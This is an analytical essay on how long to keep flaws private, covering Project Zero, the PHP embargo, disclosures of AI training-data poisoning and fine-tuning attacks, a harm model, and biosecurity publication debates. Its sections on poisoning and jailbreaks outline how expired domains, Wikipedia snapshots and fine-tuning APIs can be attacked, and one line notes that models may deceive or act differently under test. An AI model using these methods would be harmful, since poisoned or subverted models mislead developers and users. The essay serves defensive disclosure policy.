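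If a vendor responds to a report but refuses to fix the flaw, researchers may publish without waiting. Under its rules until November 2026, Project Zero published the details of such a flaw immediately. It reasoned that there was nothing to keep secret if the vendor did not consider the flaw a security problem.

### What starts each clock

The main deadlines start from different events. CERT/CC counts from when it receives a report, while Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* counts from when the team notifies the vendor. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, sets much shorter deadlines that start only when a manufacturer learns that someone is exploiting a flaw, but these are for telling the authorities, not the public (European Commission, *Cyber Resilience Act*).

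| | Clock starts | Time allowed | What shortens it | What extends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Initial report | 45 days to publication | Active exploitation or an especially serious threat | A fix that needs changes to a standard or to core parts of an operating system |
| Project Zero | Notice to the vendor | 90 days to publication | Active exploitation (7 days), publication by someone else, or the vendor's request | Rare exceptions to prevent harm on a wide scale |
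| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer learns of active exploitation | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, and 14 days after a fix for a final report | No provision | No extra time to report, but authorities may delay passing the report on |

CERT/CC also negotiates dates with vendors, so its default is 45 days, which it calls "pretty tough" for a large organisation. Project Zero negotiates much less. In twelve years it has made exceptions five times, for ten flaws in total.

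From 2021 until 13 November 2026, Project Zero followed a rule known as "90+30". A vendor had 90 days to release a patch. If it met that deadline, the team published details 30 days after the patch, so that users had time to install it. A vendor that was nearly finished on day 90 could get up to 14 more days, but the team still published the details by day 120.

The new rule, "Full 90", drops the extra 30 days and the grace period. The team publishes on day 90 whatever has happened by then. This gives fast vendors slightly more time between patch and publication, and slow vendors much less. If a vendor patches a flaw on day 47, the details come out 43 days later instead of 30. If it patches on day 85, users have only five days to install the patch before publication.

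Since 29 July 2025, Project Zero has announced the vendor, product, report date and deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. Willis (2025) explained that many products contain components from other companies. For example, a chip maker may finish a fix long before the phone makers who use its chips add it to their own updates. An early announcement lets those phone makers know that a fix is coming and ask about it.

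Willis said the announcements would contain nothing that materially helped an attacker find the flaw. The security expert Bruce Schneier had "mixed feelings" about the idea (Schneier, 2025, *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*). OpenAI has since warned that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability" (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*). Naming a large product probably gives little away, since attackers search popular products anyway, but naming a small component could help them much more now that they can have an AI model search it. Project Zero has kept the announcements under its new policy.

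The European deadlines took effect on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer uses a single online platform to report to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to the national computer security team of the country where it has its main base. That team passes the report to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold, unless it has exceptional security grounds for delay. Organisations that support open-source projects have the same duty to the extent that they help develop the product, according to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026). A flaw that only a researcher has demonstrated does not trigger these deadlines. Government agencies put the flaws they find themselves through separate equities processes, in which officials decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for their own use.

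### A secret shared with many organisations

Someone who reports a flaw to a single vendor only has to trust that company to keep it secret. When many products share a flaw, dozens of organisations may have to prepare a fix at the same time, and any of them could leak the details. Such shared flaws are the closest equivalent in ordinary software to a weakness shared by all AI developers.

CERT/CC and Project Zero differ on whether to share a report before publishing it. CERT/CC shares it with trusted parties who can contribute to a solution, often including vendors whose products do not have the flaw, and with critical infrastructure sites that it thinks are at risk. Project Zero by default refuses requests from third parties, because it has seen wider sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. Even so, its longest wait was for a problem that affected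 several vendors. It held back Spectre and Meltdown, weaknesses in the design of computer processors, for 216 days.

The PHP case of 2026 shows how such an embargo can work for weeks and then fail. An outside audit had pointed to one of the two flaws in 2024. The PHP security team decides by consensus, and every fix it considered risked breaking existing programs or creating new problems. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that work on a fix repeatedly stalled because nobody had yet shown that an attacker could use the flaw to run code on a server.

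On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security company Calif reported both flaws and made their full impact clear. Calif had found one of them with an OpenAI model, and another security company, Wiz, found both independently. The PHP Foundation's security staff made fixing the flaws their top priority. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes the company leading a coalition over the next two months while PHP's maintainers wrote the fixes. Wiz, Cloudflare and others prepared protections for websites. The coalition also brought in the White House, CISA and foreign partners. Distributors, who package PHP for their own users, received the patch in advance.

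Rumours appeared on social media on 19 October. The next day the PHP team announced a release for 14:00 UTC on 21 October and said it might publish sooner if details leaked or attacks began (Redmond, 2026, *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*). Calif then mistakenly published a video of its attack working. It deleted the video, but copies circulated and helped other people develop their own attacks. The PHP Foundation looked at several of these attacks on the evening of 20 October and found none that worked.

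Early on 21 October, the distributor Chainguard released software containing the fix before the PHP project had published it. Chainguard's customers could update, but attackers could also study the fix while other PHP users waited for it. The PHP project published its patches later that day, 71 days after Calif's report. This was a day earlier than planned, and the project could not publish sooner because it was still packaging the fix.

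Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the early release by pointing to reports that attackers were already exploiting the flaws. Barnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that these reports do not hold up. However, InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches came out. The attempt would then predate the reports Lorenc cited, which suggests that somebody had found the flaw independently or that word had leaked earlier. But the attempt may not have succeeded, and the PHP team had reserved for itself the decision to release early. If each distributor can make that decision alone, an embargo will last only until the distributor that trusts the others least decides to end it.

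The embargo still achieved a good deal. It held for about ten weeks among many organisations, and website defenders had protections ready. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, judged that the companies "almost pulled it off". But when the embargo ended, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, and Cisco researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a patch. The patches covered only PHP versions the project still supported, and at least 758,000 internet addresses were running older ones. On 19 November, Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reported fixes for seven more critical flaws, one of which came from an incomplete repair in October.

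OpenAI drew on the case to propose a five-stage process, which Zorz describes. Maintainers and researchers first confirm the flaw and test a fix, including by asking AI models to get around it. They then give early notice to organisations that can protect others, such as security companies and hosting providers. Next they bring in governments, and once the plans are settled they tell a wider group of distributors and operators. When the patch is out, they publish guidance and help people install it. Maintainers decide who hears early, based on each organisation's protective role, the time it needs and its ability to keep sensitive information safe.

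These criteria would probably not have prevented the PHP leaks. Vetting could not have kept the secret from Calif, which was the finder, and Chainguard was the kind of distributor that needs early notice. A stricter embargo would need to penalize anyone who breaks it, for example by excluding them from the next one.

Even with PHP, a single team could write the fix and distributors only had to pass it on, an advantage AI developers would lack against a shared poisoning attack. AI developers also have fewer established channels for spreading a warning. CERT/CC accepts reports about AI systems, but *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that companies that receive such a report do not share it by default, so the finder has to contact each affected developer separately.

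### How AI-found flaws shortened the windows

PHP was one of many such cases. In June 2026 the security company Trail of Bits and OpenAI began using AI models to look for flaws in open-source software. In the first week they found hundreds of bugs and proposed 64 code changes across 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). Maintainers, many already overstretched, had to separate real flaws from plausible false alarms. PHP's security team is a small group of volunteers and contractors.

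Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) gives this as one reason for replacing 90+30, because the team can no longer negotiate with vendors over every report. Project Zero will still track whether vendors have fixed their flaws, but this will no longer affect when it publishes. The window will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

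Silvanovich's other reasons concern attackers, who also have AI models and so are more likely to find the same flaw while the vendor is still fixing it. Attackers can also work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so the team stopped waiting an extra 30 days after a fix to publish the details. If attackers can learn the details from the patch, withholding them mostly keeps defenders uninformed.

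Anthropic announced similar changes three days later in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Its window will shrink from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports it makes on 1 January 2027. It will also aim to contact an outside coordinator after 15 days without an answer, instead of 30. The company says it increasingly sees different finders discover the same bug. This happened with the PHP flaws, which Calif, OpenAI, Wiz and Trail of Bits all found, although some of these companies were working together.

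The two policies differ on whether a more serious flaw should have a shorter deadline. Silvanovich argues that severity has no effect on how likely attackers are to find a flaw, so it should not affect the deadline. Anthropic gives vendors less time for serious flaws, presumably because users have more to lose if attackers find one first. Anthropic still waits after a patch before sharing full technical details, though it is cutting that wait from 45 days to 30. It evidently thinks some attackers won't reconstruct a flaw from its patch.

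Vendors told Project Zero that an immediate cut would expose users to unfixed flaws. They also warned that companies would neglect more serious flaws that had no deadline, or stop trying to meet a deadline they considered impossible. The team responded by phasing in the change over more than a year.

The AI progress that is shrinking the windows has also strengthened their first objection. Project Zero used to argue that publishing an unfixed flaw gave attackers little help, because anyone skilled enough to turn its report into a working attack could also find flaws alone. But if an AI model can now build an attack from a patch, it can probably build one from a detailed report too. Publishing a flaw after a vendor misses its deadline would then do much more harm than it did in 2019. AI has also made long secrecy less reliable, but shorter windows will help only if vendors fix flaws faster.

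PHP's maintainers needed 71 days to patch the flaws, even though they treated them as their top priority and had help from some of the best-equipped companies in the field. Under a strict 30-day window, the details would have become public on 10 September, about six weeks before the patch. Both new policies allow for such cases. Anthropic will agree to a longer schedule for software that is hard to update or flaws that require a change to a technical standard, and Project Zero can still make an exception to prevent widespread harm.

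Anthropic has also had trouble keeping to its existing deadline. In November it said some serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier were overdue for publication, and it gave the maintainers another 30 days. To ease the load on maintainers, it agrees on a manageable pace with a project before sending many reports and includes a patch or workaround where it can. The new windows do not apply to flaws that an AI model has found but no person has reviewed.

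## How long should an attack on AI training be kept private?

A disclosure window helps only if somebody can use the time. The 90-day norm in software is based on a vendor being able to write a patch, which is only sometimes possible for attacks on training. The people who maintain a dataset can often repair it within months, and a company that sells fine-tuning can restrict the service while it looks for a defence. But nobody can repair the problem when poisoned data could be anywhere on the open web. Whoever finds an attack can reasonably give dataset maintainers several months, but when no repair is in sight, keeping the attack private does little good after a few weeks.

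### Datasets with known maintainers

Carlini and colleagues, from Google, ETH Zurich, Nvidia and the company Robust Intelligence, had found an attack that other people could stop. They had good reason to keep the expired-domain attack quiet at first, because $60 would buy 0.01% of a dataset, far more pictures than the attack needed. The team swapped 1,000 images in their own copy of the LAION-400M dataset, or 0.00025% of the data, and trained an image model on the result. The model mislabelled a chosen picture in 60% of attempts. In another test, poisoned images made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as indecent more than 90% of the time.

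Dates scattered through two versions of the paper give the order of events.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2022 | The team first looks up every domain in the datasets to see which have expired |
| August 2022 | It repeats the lookups, checks which expired domains are for sale, and begins logging downloads through domains it has bought |
| 30 August 2022 | A new dataset, COYO-700M, comes out, and the team measures its exposure the same day |
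| By 20 February 2023 | The team has told the maintainers of all ten datasets, and researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, have acknowledged the snapshot flaw |
| 20 February 2023 | The paper appears |
| May 2024 | The team presents the peer-reviewed version at a security conference |

The private notices must have gone out between the measurements and the paper. COYO-700M's maintainers cannot have heard before their dataset existed, so they had at most 174 days' notice. If the other maintainers heard after the first lookups, they had less than ten months. An early version of the paper, apparently the one from February 2023, already reports that six datasets had adopted the proposed checks. If that date is right, Carlini and colleagues got those repairs before the public knew of the attack. According to the paper's listing, the conference version followed fifteen months later, so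 the team did not wait for peer review before making the attack public.

Secrecy also protected the repair. The cryptographic fingerprints that Carlini and colleagues proposed are useful only if someone takes them from the original pictures. If the team had published first, an attacker could have bought domains and swapped pictures before the maintainers took their fingerprints, and every later check would have accepted the poisoned pictures. Where the team still had original or nearly original data, they stored their own fingerprints as a backup.

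The wait left some people exposed. Over six months of logging, the team counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned, or over 130 a month. In a 2023 workshop talk, *Practical poisoning of machine learning models*, Carlini said the attack could have reached anyone who had used LAION-400M in the previous six months. Earlier publication would have helped those people only by persuading them not to download, since most had no fingerprints to check against. A few more months of silence probably did little harm, because the weakness had already existed for years and the team found no sign that anyone had exploited it in the two datasets it searched.

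The repairs covered six of the ten datasets, but all six belong to only two families, LAION and Conceptual Captions. Two of the other four, FaceScrub and PubFig, already came with fingerprints, but almost none of the downloading scripts checked them. The team patched the tool that made about three quarters of the requests they logged, adding an option to check fingerprints.

Using that option can exclude much of a dataset. Of the 3.3 million images originally in one Conceptual Captions dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their fingerprints. Most of the others had presumably changed for innocent reasons. Requiring a match therefore leaves about a third of the original dataset, and some developers will prefer to take the risk of skipping the check.

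The later version of the paper covers three more datasets, and none of them provides fingerprints, even though all three came out after the first version had published the warning. By comparison, direct contact with owners was followed by repairs to six datasets out of ten. Three datasets are too few to prove much, and their makers may never have seen the paper. But this is some evidence that someone who finds an attack and can identify the dataset owners should write to them rather than rely on them to read about it.

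The team published the Wikipedia attack without waiting for a fix. In the later version of the paper, they still describe copying articles in sequence as Wikipedia's current method, and they estimate that 22 of the 35 other language editions they examined were easier to poison than the English one. Wikimedia could have reduced the risk on its own by giving moderators a day instead of five minutes to catch bad edits before finalising a snapshot, which the team estimates would raise the share they revert from 50% to 90%. Secrecy was less useful here than with the image datasets because Wikipedia publicly documents its snapshot procedure, so anyone could have worked out the timing. The team had little to gain from waiting longer once Wikimedia's researchers had understood the problem.

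### One company's fine-tuning service

Some attacks go through a service that a single company runs. In February 2025, Davies, Winsor and colleagues showed in *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* that a company cannot reliably prevent misuse of its fine-tuning service by checking training examples and answers one at a time. They tested their attack on OpenAI's service. This was AISI's own research, not a joint team's, though at least three of the paper's authors later worked on the joint poisoning study.

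OpenAI was therefore the obvious party to warn. The first version of the full paper, *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025), does not mention a warning in its main text, acknowledgements or impact statement. AISI may still have given one, since OpenAI was among the first companies to sign a voluntary agreement with the institute and the two were working closely by that May. It is unclear whether OpenAI heard in advance and, if so, how long before.

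The impact statement gives two reasons for publishing. The researchers did not think their attack was the most practical one available, so they expected no short-term increase in risk. They also wanted to stop companies relying on a kind of defence with known limits. These are decent reasons to publish, but they don't justify skipping a private warning, because a few weeks' notice would not have conflicted with either.

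Two other teams that attacked fine-tuning services did record what they told the companies. *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024) reports that its researchers worked through OpenAI's programme for outside testers and gave the company more than 90 days' notice. When they published, OpenAI let only trusted commercial partners fine-tune GPT-4, so the general public could not launch the attack.

*No, of Course I Can!* (2025) was published faster, at most six weeks after the researchers first told OpenAI about their attack. They contacted OpenAI on 17 January 2025 and filed a formal security report six days later. OpenAI acknowledged the flaw and paid them a reward on 21 February, and the paper came out before the end of that month. The researchers also told Anthropic, and both companies confirmed that they understood the flaw and agreed to publication.

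Neither company's statement mentions a fix. The window gave them time to understand the attack and decide how to respond, which may be all a window can achieve for this sort of flaw. When Davies and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version of the AISI paper later in 2025, they recommended research into defences that analyse many examples together. Companies couldn't deploy such defences within 90 days because the research still had to be done.

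Still, a company that runs a fine-tuning service can respond to an attack in ways that nobody can on the open web. In an afternoon, it can limit fine-tuning to vetted customers or switch the service off for its most capable model. Whoever finds an attack should therefore give the company time to reproduce it and choose among such measures. Six weeks was enough in the case from early 2025. Waiting for a complete defence would leave other companies with the same kind of service uninformed, perhaps for years.

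### Attacks that nobody can patch

The 2025 joint study described an attack that no single party is responsible for fixing and that has no patch, because it works through text that anyone can post and any developer may collect. A general defence could not rely on the advantages of the earlier cases because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, a general crawl of the web has no trusted original to compare against and no moderator who reviews changes. They suggest trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many sites at once, but they leave the details to future work.

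The AISI fine-tuning team expected pretraining to be harder to defend than fine-tuning if every poisoned document looks harmless by itself. A defender would then have to examine documents in groups, and a pretraining dataset has too many possible groups to examine a useful share of them.

An attack on AI training has no patch to wait for, so private notice can only give developers time to check their data before a training run. That check takes weeks. A finder who gives private notice should set the publication date at the start, because no patch release will end the private period.

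The lack of a patch makes a long wait pointless, but it also makes publishing every detail riskier. After a vendor repairs a flaw, publishing the details does limited damage because many of the systems an attacker might try no longer have it, whereas details of an unpatched attack stay useful to attackers for as long as the weakness lasts. The finder therefore has to decide what to leave out separately from when to publish.

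### Why flaws in finished products are easier

The state institutes' best-documented disclosures concern products, and they went much faster. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for a user. Combined with a way of hijacking the agent, the flaws could have let a sophisticated attacker take over the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. CAISI at first believed that nobody could exploit the flaws, but it then built an attack that succeeded about half the time. It reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

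OpenAI could do this because it controlled the product, and a change to its own systems reaches every user at once. The flaws were also partly ordinary software bugs, which an engineer can find and fix. But a model learns from a poisoned page the same way it learns from any other page, so there is no faulty line of code to fix.

AISI's work with OpenAI in the same year had almost no disclosure window. The institute began testing safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. In that time it sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, and the two teams met about once a week. Some reports led OpenAI to change the product or its policy enforcement, and others led it to retrain the filters that detect misuse.

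Much of this work happened before the systems were released. Keeping a flaw private at that stage harms nobody, because the public can't yet use the system. AISI also had tools that attackers lack, including internal details of the safeguards and versions of the models with some protections removed. According to OpenAI, some of the failures AISI found would have been much harder for an outsider to discover, so they were more likely to stay secret. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes similar work, in which government testers found weaknesses in its filters both before and after release.

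In February 2026, according to UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the institute warned Anthropic and OpenAI before publishing an attack on deployed filters, and it withheld some details.

Companies do not agree on how quickly they can fix jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that a company can usually fix a jailbreak once it knows about it. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release. They report that Google says such fixes take long-term work across several disciplines. They dispute this because some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Both sides may be right about different jailbreaks, since blocking known examples is much easier than making a model resist attacks in general.

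A separate problem with product flaws is that they can be kept secret indefinitely. Researchers who join Anthropic's or OpenAI's reward programmes for jailbreaks involving biological, chemical or nuclear weapons have to sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even flaws the company has fixed, unless it consents to publication. Barton-Cooper and Gleave contrast this with the limited embargoes that were customary in software.

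They also describe a more open Anthropic programme for cyber jailbreaks of one model, Claude Fable 5. Anyone can report to it without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after settling the timing with Anthropic. This suggests the company could accept limited embargoes more widely, though instructions for a weapon may warrant a longer embargo than a jailbreak that helps with hacking.

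### A written rule

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, is one of the few organisations that have written down how they will treat flaws in AI systems that nobody can patch. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026, follows a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that requires evaluators to publish such a policy.

Transluce's policy classifies a flaw as a security vulnerability if people widely agree that it is undesirable, malicious users could soon do real harm with it, and a specific, feasible fix exists. This category includes the most serious weaknesses in safeguards, such as jailbreaks that work on almost any request. Transluce will generally tell the developer first. If the system is already public, it will generally publish within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait longer and the developer is making a real effort to repair the flaw.

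The policy sets no deadline for other problems, which Transluce calls behavioural flaws, such as models flattering users, deceiving them or behaving differently when they detect a test. Transluce decides case by case whether to give notice. It considers whether a fix exists or the problem is an unsolved scientific one, whether the developer is likely to act during a delay, and whether secrecy would make the public safer. There is little reason to delay publication if it would help customers choose a safer product and would not help attackers much.

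The 60-day limit is shorter than the 90 days that were standard in software when Transluce wrote the policy, but it matches the limit Project Zero will adopt in February 2027. It is also much shorter than the time COYO-700M's maintainers may have had. Sixty days might have been too short for the maintainers of the image datasets, who had to find original data and fingerprint hundreds of millions of pictures, but the clause that allows more time by agreement would probably have covered them.

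The policy covers flaws that Transluce finds when it evaluates AI systems, so it extends to attacks on training only by analogy. A missing fingerprint fits the firm rule well because the repair is specific and feasible. A poisoning attack on pretraining fits neither category. Like a security flaw, it can be dangerous and plainly undesirable, but it has no feasible fix, and it has little in common with a model that flatters people. Under the policy's logic, it would be judged case by case, which is reasonable but gives the finder no set date for disclosure.

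Several exceptions apply to the whole policy. Transluce may withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as details that help someone produce a dangerous material. It is particularly concerned about systems that nobody can feasibly patch, including models whose weights anyone can download. It may also tell developers more than it tells the public. The policy can therefore set a deadline for announcing that a weakness exists while keeping the instructions for exploiting it private.

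Another exception covers binding agreements. If Transluce promises confidentiality in return for special access to a system, that promise overrides the 60-day deadline, and Transluce commits only to following the spirit of its policy as far as the agreement allows. Transluce may also skip the notice for developers with a pattern of retaliating against researchers. A joint team could not use the policy unchanged, because the developer that the deadline is meant to pressure may be on the team.

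### When waiting does more harm than publishing

A simple model makes the trade-off clearer. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has measured these quantities for a real attack. Suppose a finder must choose between keeping an attack private until someone fixes it and publishing at once. Let

- h be the monthly harm while the attack is widely known and unfixed,
- s be the lower monthly harm while it is private,
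- Fp be the number of months to a fix after publication, and
- Fn be the number of months to a fix after private notice.

Waiting does s × Fn of harm in total and publishing does h × Fp, so waiting is better when

s × Fn < h × Fp.

Suppose h is 10 and s is 1, so publication makes each month ten times as harmful. The first row below resembles a flaw whose owner can repair it. The second resembles an attack that needs new research to fix, which might take a few people working in private ten years.

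| | Fn | Fp | Harm from waiting | Harm from publishing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairable flaw | 3 | 1 | 3 | 10 | Wait |
| No known fix | 120 | 6 | 120 | 60 | Publish |

Dividing both sides of the inequality by s × Fp gives Fn/Fp < h/s. The finder should wait if publication would raise the monthly harm by a larger factor than it would speed up the fix. In the first row, publication makes the fix three times as fast but each month ten times as harmful. In the second, it makes the fix twenty times as fast. A flaw that would take five years to fix whether or not the public knew about it should be kept private, so the length of the fix is not enough to decide whether to publish.

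The case for publishing an unpatchable attack therefore depends heavily on Fp. Six months is an optimistic guess for a problem that needs new research. If a fix came 12 months after publication, publishing and waiting would do equal harm. If it came after two years, publishing would do twice as much harm as waiting. Anyone who argues for immediate publication because no patch exists also needs a reason to think that many more researchers will work on the problem and succeed.

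The ratio h/s also varies, and is small when attackers already know most of the method, because they then learn little from publication. The gibberish attack had been published before the joint study, which moves h/s towards 1 for the method, though perhaps not for the finding that a few hundred documents are enough. For the expired domains, s seems to have been close to zero, since the team found no sign of an attack in the data they searched. That favoured waiting, as did the risk that attackers would swap the pictures before anyone had fingerprinted them.

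Among other simplifications, the model treats s as constant, but a secret becomes less safe as more people hear it and as AI models make it easier for someone else to find the same flaw. If the attack in the first row leaked after one month, the total harm could reach 11, slightly more than if the finder had published immediately. If the attack in the second row leaked after a year and the leak led to a fix within six months, the total harm would be 72, less than with ten years of successful secrecy but more than with publication at the start.

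It also assumes that harm stops when somebody finds a fix. But a fix does not repair models already trained on poisoned data, so h and s would have to include harm that occurs years after an attacker plants the data. Publication can also undo some of the harm from the private period, if developers remove the planted pages before training on them.

It also doesn't allow for partial publication. A finder who announces the weakness but withholds the instructions for exploiting it may lower h without slowing the fix much, at least if defenders can work from the general finding. And it treats Fn as fixed, though a deadline can change Fn. A vendor who knows that publication is coming may finish in three months a fix that would otherwise take a year, which is why Project Zero stopped letting vendors choose the date.

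A real window usually combines the two choices, with private notice first and publication on a fixed date whether or not anyone has found a fix. For the repairable flaw, a two-month deadline would expire a month before the repair is ready. The flaw would do 2 units of harm during the two private months and up to 10 more after publication, for a total of up to 12, compared with 3 if publication waited for the repair. That supports Transluce's provision for extra time when a developer is clearly working on the problem.

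For the attack with no known fix, two months' notice raises the total only from 60 to 62, even if the developers who hear early achieve nothing. The notice lowers the total if their head start shortens the period when the attack is public and unfixed by more than 0.2 months, or about six days. A company that used the two months to check the data for its next training run could easily shorten that period by more.

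## How does biosecurity decide what to withhold?

Biosecurity aims to keep dangerous organisms, toxins and the knowledge of how to make them from anyone who would misuse them. People in the field argue mostly about which details to publish at all and who may see the rest. Software researchers who set a deadline expect to publish nearly everything eventually, so they mostly argue with the vendor about the date. Waiting would often gain biosecurity little. A software patch can make a published exploit useless, but a vaccine against a new virus takes months at best to develop and longer to reach everyone, and the method for making the virus still works afterwards. Readers copy a paper as soon as it appears, so a journal cannot take back a method it regrets printing.

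Withholding details also has drawbacks. Other scientists need the methods to check a result and build on it, and health officials may need them to recognise a dangerous strain. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) ("dual use" means that the same research can help or harm) describes significant debate over this between and within scientific communities.

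### Two papers on bird flu

In autumn 2011, two teams were waiting to publish papers on H5N1 bird flu, a virus that had killed many of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had submitted its paper to Science, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin had submitted to Nature. Each team had altered the virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both teams.

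NIH asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review the manuscripts. *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (Collins, 2012) describes the board as an independent expert committee that advises federal agencies. Fouchier's main result was already public by then. Scientific American and New Scientist had both reported on the work in September, according to the online timeline *H5N1*, so the board could only try to protect the details.

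In December the board recommended removing key details from both papers because it feared bioterrorism and an accidental release of the viruses. NIH agreed. The recommendation was not binding, but both journals held the papers back, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. US officials said they would find a way to show the missing details to scientists who needed them, but they had no system for this when the board met again in the spring.

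By then the authors had revised their papers and given the board more data. On 29 and 30 March 2012 the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. It approved the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6, according to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* reported that the board wanted further revisions to that paper. The reversal does not prove that the December request was a mistake, since the board was judging different manuscripts. The six votes against Fouchier's paper show that even experts who had studied the same evidence for months disagreed about how dangerous it was.

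NIH accepted the new advice on 20 April. CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012) reported that Fouchier still could not send his revised paper to Science, because the Dutch government was using export-control law to stop him. Export controls usually cover goods such as weapons parts, but they can also cover technical information sent abroad. The government granted a licence a week later. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May, and Science published Fouchier's in June.

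Only the Dutch government used a legal power to stop a paper. The board could only make recommendations. NIH could endorse them and might consider the episode when the teams next applied for money, but it had already paid for these experiments. The journals could decline to print the papers, but rejected authors can go to another journal. The December request held for three months because NIH, the editors and the authors cooperated.

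On 29 March, while the board was meeting, the US government issued a policy under which agencies would review research on 15 dangerous organisms and toxins. After a review, agencies could classify the work or end its funding (Aftergood, 2012, *New Policy on Mitigating Risks of Bio Research*). The policy allowed officials to step in before a finished manuscript reached an editor.

### Control through funding

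Later US policies kept to this approach, with mixed results. A 2017 policy sent the riskiest proposals to a panel in the health department, but the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them, according to Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine critical of the system. In 2024 the Biden administration issued a new policy meant to clarify which experiments needed that level of review. Under this policy, universities and funding agencies checked research mainly at the funding stage and while it was under way.

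The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work and called for a replacement policy. Gain-of-function research gives an organism or toxin new or stronger abilities. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied how biosafety staff saw the change, describe the 2024 policy as introduced and then quickly rescinded.

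The replacement took more than fourteen months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as helping it spread or resist treatment, if this could seriously harm society. It also bans funding for life sciences research in countries of concern. Work that might fall under the bans can go ahead only after review.

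| Stage | What the July 2026 policy asks for | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Researchers state in writing whether a proposal might be dangerous, and a national review body examines those that might | Agencies may not fund prohibited work |
| Experiment | Researchers stop at once if the work may have become dangerous, and report it within 24 hours | Violators can lose their grants and be shut out of federal life sciences funding for up to five years |
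| Publication | Journals consider extra review, and authors describe their precautions if a journal asks | Mostly advice, unless a grant sets conditions |

The policy is weakest at publication, the stage where the H5N1 dispute took place. Journals "should consider" special procedures but are not obliged to. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary by the health department's preparedness agency, adds that officials do not intend to impede publication of basic or applied research.

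However, officials can influence publication through the grant. A researcher whose project needs review must submit a plan for reducing its risks, which may include telling a journal's publisher about the work before submitting a manuscript. The policy also counts information hazards, which are risks from the spread of true information, among the harms that can make research dangerous. A reviewer could therefore object to a project because of what its results would teach people, even if the laboratory were perfectly safe.

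Stopping an experiment protects its details better than removing them from a paper, but reviewers then have to judge results that do not exist yet, and may block work that would have proved harmless or useful. The American Society for Microbiology objected in July that the policy's broad categories would hamper the country's response to outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research.

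The policy calls the national panel an "independent third-party review body". The agencies that fund the research will choose its members, who will be officials and outside experts without conflicts of interest, so the panel will be more independent of the researchers than of the government. Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set it up and until 17 November to issue guidance to research institutions. Projects already flagged as possibly dangerous stay paused until the panel and the guidance are in place, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

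Two kinds of research largely escape the ban. Privately funded laboratories do not have to comply, although institutions that also take federal money must report such work every year. Purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, may also continue unless it involves a country or organisation of concern. The White House will instead convene a group to monitor work that combines AI and biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The best-known recent case of withholding in biology involved a private company and began with purely computational work.

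### A warning to the companies that make DNA

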